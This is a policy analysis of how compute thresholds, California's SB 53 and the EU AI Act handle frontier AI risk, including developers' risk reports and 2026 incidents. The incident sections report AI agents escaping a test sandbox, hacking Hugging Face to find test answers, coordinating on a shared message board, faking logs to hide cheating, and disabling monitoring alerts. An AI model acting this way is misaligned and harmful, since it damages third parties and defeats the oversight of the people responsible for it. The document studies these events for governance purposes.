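The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. The factor is six because training uses each parameter in about three multiply-and-add steps per token, one to make a prediction and two to correct it, and each step counts as two operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

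Officials can compare the two estimates with each other and with the electricity used during the run. If the developer rented its chips, they can also check the cloud company's billing records. These comparisons would expose large errors but not small ones, because careful estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat only a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence that a company had broken the rules. A developer could therefore report a run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations as 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, and probably escape suspicion. It could hide more by inventing a consistent set of documents.

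### If progress is gradual

Computation predicts capability reasonably well when developers keep using similar methods. Language models' errors fall smoothly as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) extends this idea to finished models by estimating, for each task, how high scores reach for a given amount of computation in pre-training, the initial and usually largest phase of training. A regulator could use such a curve to turn the computation figure in a developer's notice into a range of likely scores months before the model existed. If the range included scores that would indicate a dangerous capability, officials could book specialist testers in advance.

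But outsiders can plot the same trend without notices. To show that its threshold exceeded nearly every model then in use, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited a public tracker from the research group Epoch AI, although it had already surveyed the companies. If progress is gradual, a notice mainly adds the developer's name, a date and a reliable figure for a run that the company might otherwise have kept secret. These details help with planning tests but improve the forecast only modestly.

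Notices also become less useful as they multiply. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations by 2026, and they recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly defend computation as a first filter because officials can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. But they say regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs.

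### If progress is sudden

Notices would warn officials of one kind of jump, a training run far larger than any before it. Erben and colleagues estimate that training computation grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a run ten times as large as the previous record would be about a year and a half ahead of the trend, and officials would know about it before the model was finished.

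A government would get no warning of a better algorithm from such a report. Suppose two companies each report a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, but one trains ten times as efficiently. Its model could be as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^27 operations by the old method, and the reported numbers would not show the difference. Erben and colleagues observe that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, and that experiments to measure efficiency at this scale are prohibitively expensive.

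Training after the main run can have a similar effect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that very little additional training can teach a model to use extra computation well when it answers a question, and that this can improve performance significantly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. A company could use a tenth of that amount to make an existing model much more capable without having to notify the Commission.

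Developers can also put more computation into inference, the stage at which people use the model, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses these techniques. The figures are illustrative, but 10^24 is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American order attaches any duty to computation used for inference.

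Researchers disagree about how much the link between training compute and capability has weakened. In 2025 Erben and colleagues accepted that it had weakened, but saw no sign that low-compute post-training had made thresholds useless. A year later, Ansari argued that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Both would keep the thresholds as a first filter. The Commission can designate smaller models, which helps, but only once somebody has recognized what those models can do.

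Regulators could learn more from a notice by comparing it with later test results. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported computation, because the developer may have understated the figure. The same comparison could reveal a large algorithmic improvement. They also mention researcher Alan Chan's proposal that developers predict a model's test results before full training begins. If the predictions were badly wrong, officials would learn before release that the company didn't understand its own methods.

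Disclosure is better than licensing only if it reduces the loss from sudden progress. Reports on large training runs could help if the progress came from scale alone, or if officials used the reports to arrange tests as soon as training ended. Recording a compute figure without acting on it would prevent very little of the loss.

### Finding runs that nobody reports

A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could simply not report a run. Erben and colleagues describe several ways to find it:

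- Cloud companies could identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks must identify their clients. Executive Order 14110 included a version of this for foreign customers.
- Governments could keep a register of large clusters and their owners, as the American proposal would have done, and require chip sellers to report big sales.
- They could look for undeclared clusters with satellite images and data on energy use.

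Each method of checking reports has weaknesses. A developer can split a run between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate. Relying on whistleblowers may be the cheapest way to check.

Ansari proposes extending monitoring from training to inference and assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control it. Fifteen can already draw on some commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Monitoring individual uses of a model raises much more serious privacy problems than counting the operations in a training run.

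### Whether anyone has used the notices

Companies did answer the American survey, since the 2024 proposal made allowance for those that had completed it. The government appears not to have published what it learned or did as a result. The Defense Production Act restricts publication, so officials may have used the answers privately.

The European evidence is slightly better but indirect. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but no list or count of notices seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office may have identified those providers from their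 notices, but the leading companies are so well known that it could have done so without them. There seems to be no public evidence that a notice has led to an information request, a test or a restriction.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt, recommends giving governments the resources to protect, analyze and respond to what companies report. The AI Office has begun to build that capacity and, Mätzler reports, has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. A notice filed today could therefore lead to a compulsory test, which the Commission had no power to order before August.

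## Can outsiders rely on what the companies publish?

A notice about a training run contains a figure that officials can roughly check against electricity use and chip rentals. The documents that SB 53 makes large developers publish are harder to check, because they mostly contain a company's judgments about its own models, made with tests and thresholds that it chose.

Under SB 53, a false statement is harder to punish than a broken promise. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, and an outsider will usually need internal records to prove that a statement was false. The published documents alone may be enough to prove a broken promise if the promise was specific.

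### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, accused the company of breaking a promise. The dispute was about extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the policy but also called the policy's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had clarified the promise in the safety report published with the model, where it explained that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

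The second accusation, made in September, is harder to attribute to wording. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It would assign each model a risk tier from one to three in every category, with specific safeguards for each tier.

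OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these releases gave no tier in any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

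OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match particular regulations. But the newer document does more than describe existing practices, because it also contains the promise to assign tiers. On the reported facts, OpenAI seems not to have kept that promise. Whether it broke the law is a separate question. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

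The Midas Project found the gap without inside information, by comparing the May framework with the system cards. The law had made the difference between them a possible offense. This is evidence in favor of publication duties, but it doesn't show that Astra was dangerous, or even that OpenAI had failed to study loss of control privately.

The case also gives other companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If OpenAI had written only that it would consider loss of control where appropriate, nobody outside the company could have shown that it hadn't. SB 53 still lets OpenAI rewrite its framework that way. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the detail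 of the frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### A public report and a private one

Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than a typical system card by estimating, for each threat, how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. Disclosing the gap suggests that Anthropic wasn't only trying to look good. But during those eleven months the company was wrong about its own safeguards, and anyone relying on its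 documents would have been too.

The most contentious passage was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, capabilities could rise much faster than the trend, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

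Anthropic said publicly in August that its research was significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim the same day, along with the company's statement that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, which it showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would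 have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

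An investigator would probably struggle to punish this understatement under SB 53. The central estimate was just under two, so it was accurate to call it less than two, and Anthropic could say that it had reported its best guess in good faith. The public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. METR detected the omission because it had both texts, but no one could have done so from the public version alone.

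METR's correction came almost four months after the report's cutoff. Cotra writes that in the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. California's Office of Emergency Services may have received something earlier through the confidential summaries of risk from internal use under SB 53, but the public can't find out whether it did.

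METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence before. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, put the risk from AI-automated research at "very low", partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then wrote an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In that case, outside review was on course to improve what the public could read, although METR published its findings only in May.

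### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's other November document estimates how much faster Anthropic's research is going. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews. They also studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

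Anthropic gave METR unusual access, showing it scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them. METR didn't ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score.

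| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment, including evidence the public can't see | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI scores with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

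Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. That choice can change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden improvement and otherwise an unchanged pace. Including the newest internal models made a lasting acceleration much harder to dismiss and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Models that stay inside a company need no release report, so someone who read every such report would have missed the stronger evidence.

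METR was more tentative about the cause, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors played a large part in late 2025. The staff it interviewed disagreed. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had shortened the day or two each used to take, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

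Outsiders can check part of this for consistency. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report, notes that progress comes from both more training computation and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only the algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If that matters as much as their labor and hasn't grown any faster, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times (three squared) as much effective labor. Cotra estimates that the increase in effective labor was four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and is perhaps ten times now, because good ideas get harder to find.

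In informal polls where they voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is strikingly close to the calculated figure, but both numbers are uncertain. The calculation uses a very simple model of research, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several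 plausible interpretations, and that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions cover some of the most consequential findings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears on whether progress will be gradual or sudden, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders can recalculate a benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's word about the bottlenecks.

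Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Some of Anthropic's secrecy is easy to defend. For example, publishing a technique that doubles the speed of research could leave everyone less time to prepare.

That defense works less well against a confidential request. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to provide the report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) answered the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping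 the material from the public but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

### Outside auditors

The audit that Illinois will require from 2028 would catch some of these problems. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance with its own framework would find the risk tiers missing. An auditor at Anthropic would see the unredacted text, but it is less clear that they would object to "not yet by a factor of 2".

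An audit's value depends largely on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers had only METR's word for this. The review was also based on the internal report alone. By November, METR was working with much more data and had an agreed right to disclose any redaction.

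In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have employee-like access. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These arrangements are voluntary, and SB 53 doesn't require them.

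Other companies have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. So heavy redaction isn't inevitable, and it may be specific to questions about how a company improves its models, which competitors most want to know.

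Testing can reveal flaws that even an accurate safety framework could omit because the company doesn't know about them. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, that also revealed new weaknesses.

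Bringing in evaluators creates a risk, because secrets can leak from them too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra values outside evaluators but thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may even score well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence itself so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

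This seems right about verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe", but the problem is smaller for narrower checks. An auditor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to notice a missing section in a system card, a miscounted survey answer or a private estimate that differs from the public one. The November assessment is an intermediate case. METR gave a range, disclosed disagreement within its own team and separated measurement from judgment. But the assessment still falls short of Cotra's standard, because other researchers can't examine the evidence behind the judgment.

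### Powers to check, and people who can speak

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as applying the Working Group's "trust but verify" approach, but the verification part is much less developed than the trust part. SB 53 gives no agency the routine power to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a framework, which the European Commission now has. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

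Staffing that system will be difficult, because the same small group of people moves between the companies and their overseers. After working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the governor's expert group, joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and was an early advocate of transparency rules, is now at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit their work, and the state office badly needs experts, but they make fixed conflict-of-interest rules, such as those in the Illinois law, more important.

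Legislatures have a blunter tool, the subpoena. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without publishing it. A subpoena works only if lawmakers already know what to ask for, and they know about this evidence because METR was allowed to say it existed.

Without an auditor or a subpoena, outsiders have to rely on the company's own employees as a check on what it publishes. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom the law protects and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company,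 and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Most of the people who would notice that research had doubled in speed are the engineers and researchers doing it, and few of them have such jobs. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. An engineer at OpenAI could rely on it to report that the company had skipped an assessment it had promised. An engineer at Anthropic who thought that "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading would have weaker protection, because the statement was probably legal.

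## Did the reporting rules catch the AI incidents of 2026?

Companies choose what to promise in a safety framework, but legislatures decide which incidents they must report. In July 2026, an accident at OpenAI tested the definitions in California's SB 53, which had been in force for more than six months. AI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", but California officials concluded that the company didn't have to report it.

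### Who learned of it, and when

The signs appeared well before July. OpenAI's 26 August technical report gives most of these dates, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
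| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | Law enforcement and the public, but nobody knows whose model was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI links an alert from the day before to the breach | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
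| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

Hugging Face therefore found out about the break-in first, and disclosed it publicly five days before the public heard of OpenAI's involvement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert that led to the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

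Governments learned of the attack in several ways. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI Office, though public accounts don't seem to give the date.

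OpenAI told the public within about a day of understanding what had happened. If SB 53 had applied, its 15-day limit would have given the company until 4 August. But 56 days passed between the first unauthorized internet access that OpenAI noticed and its announcement, and most of that delay came before the company understood the incident. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages, and a reporting duty can't make a company report something it hasn't recognized.

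### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 obliges a developer to report only a critical safety incident. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- **Weights:** somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
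- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to elicit such behavior doesn't count.

Under SB 53, the weights and loss-of-control categories apply only when someone is hurt. The intrusion injured nobody, so neither category applied, whatever the agents took and even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of them.

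The intrusion does not fall under the catastrophic-harm category because the damage was too small. The agents' conduct fit the definition in two ways, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. None of the published accounts puts the damage near $1 billion, and the law does not count a fall in a company's share value.

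The injury condition was a late addition. An analysis of the 2025 amendments for the California Legislature lists a change that limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* identifies this change as the "death or bodily injury" requirement in the weights and loss-of-control categories. Without that requirement, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July intrusion. In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted the bill on the California State Senate website with "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, and the July intrusion was arguably both.

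### The deception category

The usual explanation is that the deception category didn't apply because the agents were being tested. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local described reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation.

The statute's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could find and exploit software flaws, and its own monitoring wasn't among the targets it gave them. The exclusion therefore probably doesn't settle the matter, although a lawyer for the company could argue that a hacking test with the safeguards turned off invites models to get around controls.

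OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. Mission Local reports that METR, which investigated the intrusion, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

The harder condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hiding a stolen answer from a grading program probably doesn't meet it, but hiding activity from staff who could have stopped a cyberattack might. California's officials don't seem to have published their reasoning on this point, so the deception category is the weakest part of the case that OpenAI had nothing to report.

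At least some people expected this category to apply during testing. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gave the example of a developer discovering in routine testing that an AI system was lying about how well safety controls were working.

A later case seems to fit better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the evaluation exclusion wouldn't apply, although the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk. The public can't find out whether OpenAI reported the episode to California, because incident reports are confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the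 Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### A slightly wider definition for whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower protections add another definition of a critical safety incident to California's Labor Code. This definition, as published on FindLaw, is broader in two ways. It covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), not only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also counts unauthorized access to a model's weights that damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The loss-of-control category still requires death or injury, so the July intrusion falls outside this definition too, unless it meets the deception test.

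The Labor Code definition also has a different purpose, which is to help determine which employees are protected. A separate test determines what those employees may disclose. They can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

That test requires a danger, whereas three of the four incident categories require harm. An OpenAI safety engineer who saw agents reaching the internet in May might therefore have had a protected right to warn the state, even though the company had no duty to. The engineer would still have needed good reason to link those events to a possible catastrophe. Even then, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

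### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, but a much vaguer one. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty on providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition, as DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

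- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The July intrusion caused no known harm to anyone's health. Hugging Face is an important service for AI developers, but it isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and it recovered. Serious harm to property is more plausible. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, seriousness depends on the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage. Hugging Face verified that its public software was clean and rebuilt the affected machines, which suggests that most of the damage was temporary. A breach of fundamental rights is also possible, because the intrusion may have involved a breach of EU data protection law if the five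 customer datasets contained personal data.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, so it offers only an analogy. It describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. A definition of "incident" that depends on harm can serve that purpose only if it includes minor harm or if serious harm first occurs on a small scale.

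Lawyers have disagreed about whether OpenAI had to file its report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the July event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, written for a training company, is less sure that the July event was reportable. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, replies that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases.

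Most of the activity in July came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6, which it had released in preview in June, was also involved. If the next escape involves only a prototype, its developer will have a better argument that it does not have to report to the EU. Reporting anyway carries little legal risk, since the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

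### The incidents that came out in other ways

The July intrusion is the best case for the EU's rules, because OpenAI filed a report. It filed none for two incidents that happened in May.

In one incident, OpenAI's agents used a German website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. The independent security researchers who uncovered the incident said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

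The Australian government waited at least as long to learn of an incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered the public portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, and the government found out in September, at least 75 days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public after a phone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

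| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Formal report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| German website | May | Reuters, on 4 September | No |
| RubyGems | May | Independent security researchers, on 11 September | No |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, in September | No public record |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Yes |

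It is unclear whether OpenAI broke EU law over RubyGems or the German website. Euractiv notes that the Act doesn't settle how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) thinks the German case fell below the threshold. That seems reasonable for both cases on the public facts, since nobody has shown serious damage. SB 53 didn't cover the Medicare breach because it caused no injury, and an intrusion into an Australian government portal wouldn't obviously concern the EU either.

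Other AI companies also had incidents. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a security test, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during testing. Meta then disclosed a similar case, which the testing firm Irregular attributed to the same problem with the test environment. Anthropic later reported to the US government that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form.

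GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, observes that the public had learned of the recent incidents only through outside researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Some of these sources, such as Hugging Face, worked quickly. But finding incidents this way depends on a victim with good security, a curious reporter or a company willing to disclose something embarrassing. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

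California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the clearest sign of how much this leaves out. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, or about a third. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI.

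The Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which predate SB 53 and are not specific to AI.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to assess how its models had behaved. Their findings are the main independent account of the July intrusion. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. No law required OpenAI to give them access, and OpenAI limited what they could examine.

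They studied 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew. OpenAI had said in advance that they would publish the terms and scope of their work, so readers could at least see these limits.

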